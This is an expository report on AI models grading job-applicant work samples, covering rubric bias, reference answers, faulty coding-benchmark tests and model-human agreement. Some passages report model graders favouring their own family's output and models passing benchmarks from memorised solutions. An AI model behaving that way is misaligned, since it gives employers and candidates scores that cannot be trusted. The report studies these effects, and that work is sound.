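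A rubric weakens a model's preference for work by its own family of models but doesn't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned the unit tests (small automatic checks) for a set of programming problems into yes/no criteria, so the correct verdicts were known. They measured how often each model wrongly passed code that had failed a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.8 times as often for its own code as for code by unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its high ratio concerns rare mistakes. On medical chats with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100.

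In a separate comparison on instruction-following tasks, Pombal and colleagues found the bias significantly worse in pairwise choices than with rubrics. Every method received the same criteria, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing between two pieces and doesn't measure the effect of having no criteria. The bias could matter in hiring if one candidate drafts the memo with a model from the grader's family and another doesn't, though Pombal and colleagues tested only unedited model output.

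Rubric scoring also has its own position bias, because the model chooses a level from a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the order of five levels so that each appeared equally often in each place. An unbiased grader would then pick each place 20% of the time. Gemma 3 27B picked the last place 29% of the time on stories and 31% on news summaries, and the first place 14% and 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B picked the places almost evenly.

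Changing only the order of the rubric's levels changed which of several answers scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. Yes/no criteria don't avoid this bias, which was usually strongest with two levels or nine. A simple remedy is to score each submission with the levels in several random orders and average the results. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten. Xu and colleagues tested only open models, most of them small, so the effect may be weaker in the best commercial models.

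### What the official answer contributes

The choice of grading model should matter less if the rubric leaves the grader little to decide. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. The tasks included short answers, essays, worked mathematics, and drawings that the models described in words. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted each question and its scoring standard from the published exam papers. The standard contained the official answer and the criteria with their levels, where the exam board had published them.

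The six graders were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two cheaper models, each set to low, medium and high reasoning effort. They also answered every question themselves. Lin added one answer sheet with the official answers and one blank sheet, and had each grader score all eight sheets three times. With 24 questions per sheet, that gives 3,456 grades.

Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between the grading models explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from particular graders scoring particular answers unusually high or low. More reasoning effort when writing raised Luna's scores from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but more effort when grading changed the scores either model gave by at most 0.006.

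Using more expensive graders did not improve the scoring. When Lin had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score the same sheets, their marks differed from the cheaper graders' consensus by about as much as the cheaper graders' own marks did. The two most expensive graders agreed with each other slightly less (an intraclass correlation of 0.813) than the two cheapest did (0.913).

The 95.6% figure probably overstates how well the method would work for an employer. It pools all 24 questions, so a hard question on which every writer did badly adds to the share of variance attributed to the answers. In hiring, everyone does the same exercise, so that source of variance is missing.

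Lin took the 12 questions with the most detailed rubrics and removed parts of the guidance to find out which part of the scoring standard affected the scores. The same six graders then scored the same answers again, once under each condition.

| What the graders received besides the question | Reliability (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
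| Nothing | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well sharply reduced reliability and raised scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks. On the 100-point exercise, that increase would move a candidate from 65 to about 72, past the cutoff.

The damage depended on whether the grader could work out the answer itself. On the mathematics question and one civics question, the gaps between good and bad answers stayed as wide as before. On questions that a grader could only check against the key, the gaps shrank to about a third. More reasoning effort also began to help, perhaps because the grader now had to solve the question before marking it.

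Lin found no sign of the older biases either, toward longer answers or toward a model's own. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, yet their average marks were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to the same question did tend to score higher, but Lin attributes this to their covering more of the rubric. Luna gave its own answers 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, and Sonnet gave the two sets almost equal marks. This is weak evidence against self-preference because Lin tested only one model from each family, and the larger study by Pombal and colleagues did find some self-preference.

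No human scored any of the answers, which is the experiment's most serious limit. The empty sheet got zero all 432 times and the official answers averaged 0.990, which rules out gross failure. But the graders were given the official answers, so recognizing them was easy. Apart from these two sheets, the experiment shows only that the graders agreed with one another. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made model graders agree more with one another but not with people.

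The claim that criteria are redundant also rests on only nine of the 12 questions, each graded once per condition by each grader. The other three are essays for which the exam board publishes no official answer, so graders in the "official answer only" condition had no extra information for scoring them.

### Work samples without a correct answer

For an employer, the essay scores should be the most worrying result in Lin's experiment. The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the graders had a rubric with up to 26 levels or no guidance. Without human marks, we can't know whether six competent models wrote equally good essays or the graders couldn't tell good prose from better.

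Similarly, reliability was only 0.466 on the six questions for which the exam board had published no rubric, most of them free writing. The graders' marks for the same answer were no further apart than on other questions with several levels, but they gave every answer nearly the same mark, which left hardly any true variance in the reliability ratio. If a grader gives every memo 85, its scores are consistent but can't be used to choose between candidates.

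For the merged list, the company can supply a reference answer, and Lin's results suggest that it should focus its effort there. The design memo has no correct answer, so its scoring standard lacks the most useful part. The company can instead use the narrower criterion suggested earlier, under which the scorer checks only whether the memo names a rejected alternative and gives a reason. The drawback is that a weak reason earns the same 15 points as a thoughtful one.

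Another way is to give the grader a good memo for comparison. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this can help. Thirty-six trained annotators rated AI-written texts from 1 to 5, and the study measured how often a model grader's scores put pairs of these texts in the same order as the annotators' ratings. The model normally had a rubric, a list of traits and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. Feng and colleagues then removed each of these to see what it contributed.

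| Writing task | Everything supplied | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 72% |
| Expanding an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Revising a draft from criticism | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Writing from a short instruction | 92% | 72% | 56% |

The reference mattered most in every row, and its effect was by far the largest when the model wrote from a short instruction, the task closest to a memo. There, removing the reference cut the grader's agreement with people from 92% to 56%, barely better than a coin toss. If each figure rests on 50 pairs, as the even percentages suggest, a difference of a few points means little, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

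This supports Lin on the value of a reference, and is stronger evidence in one respect because the standard was human judgement. However, removing the rubric led to a drop of 10 to 20 points here and none on Lin's exam questions. A likely reason is that an exam key already lists what earns marks, whereas a well-written essay shows one way to succeed and the grader still needs to know which of its features count.

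A grader may reward a text for resembling the reference, even though the reference may not be the best possible text. An exam key mostly doesn't carry this risk. Feng and colleagues compared their professional reference texts blind with texts by three models, and then replaced 10.5% of the references with a model's version. A company that supplies one sample memo should probably add a second that makes the opposite trade-off and deserves the same mark.

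### What rubrics leave out

The case for open-ended judgement is that nobody can list in advance everything that makes work good. Suppose the company's reference answer merges any two customers who have the same name and address. One candidate notices that a father and son share both, keeps them as separate customers and explains why in the memo. Her list no longer matches the reference, so she loses all 40 points for correct output. Even with full marks on everything else, she scores 60 and is rejected, though an engineer reading the whole submission might well want to hire her.

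A rubric total can differ from an expert's overall view because the criteria are flawed or, even when they are sound, because experts don't necessarily add up merits with fixed weights. Educational researchers have made both points for decades. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the argument to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one thing an absolute value. Overall impressions can still affect rubric scores. A rater who likes an essay may give it higher scores on every criterion, which researchers call a halo effect.

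Yang and colleagues tested the argument with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions intended to be excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts varied six qualities together, including depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. On some tasks, a lawyer scored one version from each level against a rubric written by legal experts. On others, the lawyer chose the better version in each pair.

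| | Pairwise choice | Rubric total |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons won by the intended better version | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 0 means that a method's order was unrelated to the intended one, so the rubrics did very poorly on that measure. All eight model graders that Yang and colleagues tested also picked the version intended to be better more often when choosing between two versions than when using a rubric.

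The gap in the first row is larger than it would be for a single applicant, because that row pools about 17 judgements of each pair of levels. If 17 independent readers are each right two times in three, their majority will be right about 92% of the time. The second row is more relevant to an employer with one reader per submission. There, pairwise choice is still better, but it is wrong in a third of cases. A lawyer's preferred level matched the majority of the other lawyers in only 66.2% of cases.

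Length explains a good part of the result. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker versions so that the longer text in each pair became the shorter one, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. If extra length helps a good text as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Removing that share from the overall win rate would lower it to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54%. This estimate is rough because the rubric scores may also depend partly on length, and because a legal analysis that covers more edge cases is both longer and better.

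It is also unclear whether the experiment's result applies to rubrics in general. The intended order came from six qualities in the prompts, while the rubrics covered task-specific points that expert lawyers had chosen earlier. When Yang and colleagues compared versions from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A rubric that included depth of analysis might have recovered much more of the order. The result fits the complaint that rubrics miss qualities their writers leave out, but it doesn't show that the writers couldn't have included them.

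*iRULER* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's total scores for written work agreed better with those of two university writing tutors when the model used a rubric (a quadratic weighted kappa of .88) than when it didn't (.76). However, the tutors had also scored criterion by criterion, which favoured the rubric in this comparison, much as a test built on intended overall quality may favour overall judgement.

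On balance, the evidence supports using pairwise choice to rank a pool of memos, especially when several people read each pair. It doesn't support rejecting an applicant on that basis, because she would have nothing specific to contest and may have lost partly because of her memo's length. For the father-and-son problem, the better remedy is to have an engineer read some submissions without the rubric before the company finalizes it. If someone spots the flaw in the reference answer only after scoring has begun, the company can correct the answer and rescore everyone.

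## Scoring coding exercises

A company can run a candidate's program, which it can't do with a memo. Running the program shows what it does with a particular input, without relying on anyone's opinion. The result doesn't show whether another engineer could maintain the code, or whether the input was a fair test.

### Tests, hidden tests and partial credit

An automated test is a small program that runs the submission on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For the exercise with the two customer lists, a test might supply one list of five people and another of four, with two people on both, and check that the merged list has seven. The test needs no AI model and should give the same result every time.

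The company can show candidates a few sample tests and keep the rest hidden. If candidates could see every test, they could write a program that recognises the test files and prints the expected lists. Hidden tests also show whether a candidate thought of cases missing from the samples, such as an empty list.

Tests are a poor way to give partial credit. Suppose the company divides the 40 points for correct output among ten hidden tests. One candidate merges the lists correctly but puts the columns in a different order from the one the tests require, so she fails all ten. Like the candidate with the father and son, she loses all 40 points and can't pass. Another candidate's program ignores the second list altogether but still earns 12 points by passing the three tests in which that list adds nobody new. The number of tests a mistake affects may have little to do with how serious it is. The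 company can limit the points lost to column order by checking it in only one of the ten tests.

A model grader can also read the failed submission and rate how close it came to passing. That may be fairer to the first candidate, but it replaces a result anyone could confirm with a judgement.

The five criteria of the example divide as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Settled by | What remains to decide |
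|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 40 | Test | Nothing, once the task says which customers count as the same |
| Malformed input handled | 20 | Test | Nothing, in the rewritten version with the three broken rows |
| Readable structure | 15 | Judgement | Nearly everything |
| Own tests written | 10 | Both | Whether the candidate's tests cover the cases that matter |
| Memo gives a reason for one trade-off | 15 | Judgement | Whether a sentence in the memo counts as a reason |

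Tests determine 60 of the 100 points. The cutoff is 70, so a candidate needs at least 10 points that depend on judgement to pass. But a faulty test for correct output can make a good candidate fail even if the rest of the scoring is correct.

The criterion about the candidate's own tests needs both methods because a test can exist but be useless. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether tests are useful. It is a benchmark for coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, and some of its tasks require the agent to write tests. A program runs the agent's tests on the working code, then replaces the relevant function with an empty shell and runs them again. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second. In one task the shell returned 0, and GPT-5.4 had written a test for a case where the correct answer was also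 0, so the test passed both times.

The company could do the same by deliberately breaking each candidate's merge function and running the candidate's tests. This would expose a test that checks only whether the program finishes. It wouldn't show whether the candidate should also have tested two customers with the same name, so someone still has to decide which cases the tests should cover.

### How tests go wrong

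The best-documented faulty tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used to compare their models. Each problem gives the model a real issue report from an open-source Python project. The model's solution must pass all the hidden tests, which come from the change that resolved the issue. These tests had already been carefully checked. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

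OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, although its detailed account also includes faulty problem descriptions in that figure.

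The 138 problems were the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, not a random sample. A faulty test is one reason a model might keep failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But at least 16% of the set is faulty, because that is the share of the 500 problems that the 82 faulty ones make up if the other 362 are all sound.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a solution that used another name failed before its behavior was tested. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't mention. For example, one project had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The problem described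 only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In both examples, the tests suited the test writers' own solution. An employer runs the same risk when an engineer writes a reference program and then derives the tests from it. A colleague who attempts the exercise using only the candidates' instructions will probably find some of these faults before a candidate does.

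Tests are hard to get right even for people who know about the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, but according to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found in an audit that about 30% of its 731 public tasks had serious faults.

Poor work can also pass tests. Some tasks in *SWE Atlas* involve refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model they analysed would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks if scored by tests alone. Pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower when solutions also had to meet the required criteria about the code itself, such as removing duplicated functions.

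One of these tasks shows how the two methods complement each other. The agent had to replace a two-step process with a single function and delete the old parts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but left the old parts in place. A hidden test caught a different mistake, where the function ran the code again on a second call instead of returning the saved result. A reader would have noticed the leftover parts at once, but a test of the program's behaviour couldn't have caught them, because unused code doesn't change what the program does.

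### How well models agree with people about code

Some criteria need a judge, so it matters how well a model judges. Four studies from 2026 compared models' scores on programming work with people's scores.

*Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) tested a grader in a first-year engineering course at UNSW Canberra in Australia. Students submitted Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, its output and written explanations. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark short answers in which students wrote commands for the Linux operating system. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) graded notebooks from a machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. In the fourth study, *SWE Atlas*, models judged the work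 of AI agents.

| Study | What the models scored | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Totals for 79 student notebooks | Correlation of −0.177 |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | 1,200 short exam answers, with a rubric | Intraclass correlation of 0.844 to 0.888 |
| Hajizada and colleagues | Totals for 171 notebooks from nine lab tests | Correlations of 0.73 to 0.98 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 200 yes/no verdicts on AI-written work | Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.88 |

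These coefficients measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the graders, but only the first result is plainly a failure. The correlation of −0.177 isn't significantly different from zero (p = 0.124), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.05. Even if the true correlation were 0.05, the university could learn almost nothing from the model's scores about which students its tutors thought best.

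The software around the model may cause some of the scoring errors. Qiu and colleagues ran 120 submissions through their system, which flagged 41 for manual review and gave them a provisional zero. They analysed only the other 79. But the paper prints a comment from the model that it can't complete the evaluation because the code and text are missing, next to a tutor's comment praising the documentation. If the program sometimes failed to pass the student's work to the model, some of the scores reflect that failure rather than the quality of the work. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

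The human scores may have contributed too. They were bunched near the top, with a median of 83, which left less variation for another grader to match. Qiu and colleagues mention that tutors apply rubrics unevenly but don't report how well two tutors agreed, so it's unclear what correlation a good grader could have reached.

The model also looked much harsher than the tutors, with a mean score of 59.95 against their 80.53. Some of this gap may come from comparing different sets of students, because the tutors' mean covers 184 submissions and the model's only 79. Similar score distributions don't show that the model and the tutors recognise similar levels of quality, because shuffling the model's 79 scores among the students at random would leave their distribution unchanged. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless read the similar lopsided shape of the two sets of scores as a sign of such agreement.

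Conditions were much better in the Linux examination. Three instructors independently graded every answer with a rubric they had refined over several terms, which listed the accepted solutions and the deductions for common mistakes. Their scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949, so the models had a stable standard to match. The answers were also easy to separate. On average, the instructors gave full marks to 557 of the 1,200 answers and zero to 350, leaving only about a quarter with partial marks.

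Gemini 3.0 Pro came closest to the instructors, at 0.888. On questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, its average error was 0.10 points per question, while the instructors differed from one another by an average of only 0.028. The models also differed in how many students they would have failed. With the rubric, GPT 5.2 would have failed 38% and GLM 5 48%, compared with between 39% and 45% for the three instructors.

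Adding the rubric raised agreement for all four models by more than the gap between the best and worst models. For Gemini, agreement rose from 0.829 to 0.888. The paper describes the basic prompt as having no reference answer, but the printed version includes one. If the printed version is right, the rubric helped even though the models already had the correct answer. In Lin's experiment with Taiwanese exam questions, by contrast, criteria made no measurable difference. The Linux rubric may have helped because it included a lot that one correct command leaves out, such as other commands that work and how many points to deduct for a missing option.

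The figures in Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues' paper also give little support to their claim that agreement falls as questions get harder. Gemini's agreement was 0.894 on the easiest level and 0.883 on the hardest, and GPT 5.2's agreement was higher on the second level than on the first. They nevertheless suggest leaving the harder questions to people.

Reading individual answers showed that the models deducted marks for file names that differed from the official solution, even when the student had created those files in an earlier question and the command was correct on the student's own system. The models saw each question separately and, as far as the prompts show, nobody ran the commands for them.

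Hajizada and colleagues designed their notebook grader to avoid this mistake. In one of their examples, a student removes a variable from a model that predicts house prices, retrains it, and explains the change in the error. The right explanation depends on which variable the student removed. The grader therefore receives linked questions together, along with the output and charts from the student's code. A model writes the rubric from a reference solution, then loosens any criterion that requires the same choices as the reference. The teaching staff check the rubric, which takes 15 to 30 minutes per assignment.

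The system's total scores mostly ranked students in close to the same order as the original staff's, but some large errors occurred despite high correlations. On one lab test with 130 points, the correlation was 0.93, but the average error was 26.3 points, or 20% of the maximum. On another lab test, the average error was 4%. With a fixed cutoff, an error of 20% could easily change who passes.

In a smaller comparison of 130 question scores, the system's scores agreed with those of two instructors (kappas of 0.87 and 0.84) at least as well as the instructors' scores agreed with each other (0.77). But the comparison covered only five students, and the instructors had built the system.

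### Why the repeatability figures look so different

*SWE Atlas* and the notebook study also seem to differ on how repeatable model scores are. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 30 written answers about code five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the 510 yes/no items. Hajizada and colleagues had several OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 students five times. Only 65.2% of the students got the same total every time with GPT-4.1, and only 13.0% did with GPT-5.

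Most of the difference between 99.2% and 65.2% comes from what the researchers counted. The homework had 26 questions, and a change in the score for any one question normally changes the total. If question scores vary independently, about 98.4% of them must be identical for 65.2% of totals to be identical. By this estimate, GPT-4.1 was nearly as consistent as Opus 4.5, and no student's total moved by more than one point. The same calculation gives GPT-5 identical scores on about 92% of questions, and its totals moved by up to five points. Hajizada and colleagues attribute GPT-5's greater variation to temperature, since GPT-4.1 accepts a setting of 0 and the GPT-5 models they used require at least 1.

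The criteria in *SWE Atlas* were also easier to apply. Three experts examined each task, and the team dropped any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The prompt for refactoring tasks limits the model to deciding whether the code does what the criterion describes, not whether that is good. Under these conditions, three newer models agreed well with one another across 1,306 verdicts, with kappas between 0.739 and 0.837.

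Much of the spread comes from conditions outside the model: whether the submission arrives intact, whether the criteria are clear, whether the model sees the earlier work that an answer depends on, and whether the human scores are reliable. None of the four studies used submissions from job applicants or compared the scores with later job performance.

### What a reviewer can re-run, look up or only debate

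A reviewer with the submission, the tests and the model's comments can confirm many of the claims behind a coding score. Suppose the model's comments on the customer-list exercise include these:

| Claim in the score | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The program fails hidden test 6 | Run test 6, then compare what it expects with the instructions |
| The program stops at row 9 of the malformed file | Run the program on that file |
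| The submission contains no tests | Search every file, including the main program |
| The candidate's tests miss a broken merge | Break the merge function and run the tests |
| The same code appears at lines 40 and 112 | Open the file at those lines |
| The structure is hard to follow | Ask another engineer, who may disagree |

The first check has two parts because a test failure depends on both the program and the test. The failure may be real even when the test requires something the instructions never mentioned, as with `get_annotation`.

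A test can also fail because of the computer's set-up. OpenAI notes that the operating system or Python version could cause some tests in the original SWE-bench to fail. The reviewer should therefore run the code with the versions the candidate was told to use. If the instructions didn't name any, and the program works on the candidate's computer but fails on the company's, the failure is weak evidence against the candidate.

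When a model reads code without running it, a statement such as "The program stops at row 9" is a prediction that someone has to check by running the program. Output saved in a notebook isn't proof either, because a candidate can change the code after running it or type in a better number. Running the notebook again from the top shows what the submitted code produces.

A reviewer can't check the claim about structure by running the code. Raghavendra and colleagues replace the general quality with visible facts, such as whether two functions contain the same code. A reviewer can confirm those facts, but scoring on them, like scoring on function length, can penalize reasonable choices. For example, a candidate might repeat four lines because the alternative is harder to read.

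None of the four studies reports how well models and people agree on readability. Qiu and colleagues gave code quality 15 of the 100 points on one assignment, the same weight that readable structure has in the example, but published only the totals. The good results for criteria in general therefore only weakly support a model's readability score.

### When the program no longer shows who wrote it

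All these checks assess the program rather than the person the company would hire. A current coding model can easily merge two customer lists, so a candidate who pastes the instructions into one will probably get most of the points. A reviewer who re-runs the tests will confirm the score, but even a fully correct score can be misleading about what the candidate can do.

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes a take-home exercise he designed for job candidates at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where he is a lead on the performance optimization team. Candidates make a program run faster on a simulated chip. Their score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so no judge is needed. More than 1,000 candidates have completed the exercise since early 2024, and Hume says it helped the company hire dozens of engineers, including some excellent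 people with little experience on paper.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume made the exercise harder and cut the limit to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. The cycle count was still exact and reliable, but it had lost much of its validity because it could no longer separate the best candidates from the model.

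Anthropic allows candidates to use AI in this exercise. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested a ban. He rejected it because it would be hard to enforce and because engineers use AI on the job. Others wanted candidates to beat the model by a clear margin. Hume feared that the model would work too fast for candidates to guide it, and that their best strategy would be to sit back and watch.

Hume first tried a different problem, based on difficult work he had done himself, but Opus 4.5 solved that too when given more thinking time. He suspects it had learned from what many engineers had written about similar problems. His next version consists of puzzles in a tiny, deliberately strange programming language, and Opus 4.5 did worse on these than people did. Hume regrets the loss of realism. He says early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work, but gives no figures, and he expects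 that later models may catch up.

That loss matters because a test has to resemble the job to be a work sample. Strange puzzles are closer to a test of general ability, so the evidence on work samples doesn't automatically apply to them. It also doesn't apply neatly to the original exercise once candidates use AI, because Roth and colleagues published their estimate of .33 in 2005, before candidates could give the task to a language model.

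Reusing a well-known exercise makes the problem worse. In its audit, OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the SWE-bench solutions or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. A test that rejects good solutions can thus reward whoever has seen the answer, and the same could happen with an interview exercise that past candidates have posted online.

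Other employers are also changing their methods, though the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*, Cawley (2026) reports that the manager stopped because Claude is better at them. Software Engineering Daily's *The Technical Interview Is Broken* (2026), a podcast episode with the head of HackerRank, starts from the premise that a language model can solve any classic algorithm question at the first attempt. HackerRank, which is known for its interview puzzles, has since gone on what the programme calls an "apology tour" for years of using them. These accounts, like Hume's, come from people whose companies sell AI models or coding tests, so they may not be typical of employers.

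The company with the customer lists has to decide whether to test what candidates can do alone or with AI. It could supervise them as they work alone, or allow AI and choose a task that a model doesn't finish by itself. Hume's experience suggests that it would have to replace such a task often. Either way, it could add a short conversation about the submission. An engineer might ask the candidate to change the program so that a father and son with the same name and address stay separate. Someone who understands the code should be able to find the comparison and explain what to change, even if another person or an AI wrote the first version. The company would need a rubric for the conversation too.

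## Scoring written work samples

Nobody can run a memo. To confirm its score, a reviewer has to read it, and how much the reading settles depends on what each criterion asks. The one-page memo from the customer-list exercise shows the range:

| What the criterion asks about | Example from the design memo | How a reviewer can confirm the score |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a required element | The memo names an alternative that the candidate rejected | Find the sentence |
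| Factual correctness | The memo is right that the program keeps the newer phone number | Run the program or read the code |
| Soundness of reasoning | The reason in the memo supports the design | Follow the argument, and perhaps disagree with it |
| Quality of prose | A colleague who hasn't seen the code could follow the memo | Ask another reader, who may disagree too |

The studies of written work only partly support the expected pattern, in which people agree most about whether something is present and least about the quality of the prose, and models agree with people in the same order.

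### Finding an element and judging an argument

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) had people and models score answers about hiring from aspiring school principals in Tennessee. One question described two applicants for a teaching post. The first had an exceptional record of raising achievement, but parents had complained that this teacher was too strict. The second was popular but had a weaker record. Respondents wrote an average of 49 words on what they would do.

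The rubric covered which applicant the writer preferred and how strongly, which of six priorities the answer reflected (such as academic achievement or fit with the school's culture), and how convincing the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each answer ten times. Rubin and Grissom compared each model's average score with the average human score on 141 answers they had not used to develop the prompts.

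| Intraclass correlation | Human raters with one another | Models with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred applicant | 0.86 | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Strength of reasoning | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| Priorities present | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

The model figures are for the most detailed prompt, which included scored examples and an explanation of each score. This prompt raised the correlation by an average of 0.10 over a prompt with only the rubric, and by more for the weaker models.

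The human raters agreed less about whether a priority was present than about how good the reasoning was, the opposite of what one would expect. The rubric's wording probably explains part of this. Raters have to decide whether the answer "appears to prioritize" any of several things, so they have to infer what the respondent cares about. They also found a concern for experience in only 6% of answers and for cultural responsiveness in 5%. When answers differ this little, a few disagreements lower the correlation sharply, much as a high pass rate lowers kappa.

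The reasoning scale, by contrast, came with an exemplar for every level. An answer that just picks an applicant gets 1, and one with a multistep plan for assessing both applicants gets 5. Rubin and Grissom also scored transcripts of spoken interview answers, where the human raters again agreed more about reasoning (0.86) than about priorities (0.62). Some of those reasoning criteria came close to checking only whether an answer mentioned something. For example, an answer that never mentions recruiting gets 1, and one that mentions only a passive method, such as job postings, gets 2. An employer should therefore judge a criterion by what the rater has to do to apply it, whatever the rubric calls it.

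Rubin and Grissom conclude that models agree with people more closely on concrete criteria, such as priorities, than on reasoning. Their figures support this for the preferred applicant but not for priorities, where most models agreed with people about as much as they did on reasoning, or less. Reasoning stands out only when the models are compared with the human raters, because no model reached the human raters' 0.79 on the written answers.

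Even that comparison flatters the models, because an average of several scores is steadier than one person's. Suppose two people had scored each answer. If r is the agreement between them, a third person who was equally reliable should agree with their average at about

r × √(2 / (1 + r))

This gives 0.84 for reasoning and 0.63 for priorities. The best model's 0.74 on reasoning is therefore further below a person's score than it looks, while the best model's 0.69 on priorities is only slightly above what another person would score.

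No one's job depended on these scores, and the study didn't test whether high scorers later hired good teachers. It also compared how models and people scored men and women, and White and non-White respondents, and reported that most differences were small. But 87% of the participants were White, so 141 answers would include only about 18 from non-White respondents, too few to rule out a difference that would matter.

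### How far experts agree

Factual correctness is easy to confirm for someone who knows the facts. A memo on tax law may need a tax lawyer, who is expensive, so the employer would like to use that lawyer's time once rather than for every applicant. The lawyer could write the criteria in advance, following the rules used for *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 law and finance tasks. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write its tasks and rubrics. Each criterion had to cover one thing, allow only a yes or no, and contain all the information needed to score it.

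The last rule lets graders settle many questions of fact by checking whether something appears in the answer. For example, one criterion takes points off an answer that discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, on a task where that section is irrelevant. It takes an expert to decide that the section is irrelevant, but once the criterion is written, anybody can check whether the answer mentions it.

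The rules didn't remove disagreement, though. Independent experts who reviewed the rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. In a separate test on 101 tasks, two experts and three models marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion.

| Grader | Average Cohen's kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
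| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

If about half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.589 means the two experts gave the same verdict about 79% of the time. On a rubric with 16 criteria, the median for the finance tasks, they would differ on about three. Experts can evidently approve of a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Akyürek and colleagues pooled all the verdicts, so we can't tell from the kappa whether the experts disagreed about facts, reasoning or something else.

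The two better models agree with an expert about as well as another expert does, but higher agreement is possible. If both experts are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, a grader that was always right would reach a kappa of about √0.589, or 0.77, with each of them. A model at 0.60 therefore looks about as fallible as an expert. If the experts make some of the same mistakes, a perfect grader's kappa would be lower than 0.77, because its correct verdicts on those items would count as disagreements.

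An employer would therefore need to pay two experts to score at least a sample of submissions. With only one, it would learn how often the model and the expert differ, but not whether two experts would differ just as often. It would also need to use its own applicants' work, because models wrote all the answers in this test, and a memo that an applicant writes under time pressure may be harder to judge.

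### Strictness and leniency

Graders can disagree because one is consistently stricter or because their scores scatter in both directions. An employer can correct for consistent strictness by measuring the average difference and adding it to the stricter grader's scores, but no such adjustment can correct scatter.

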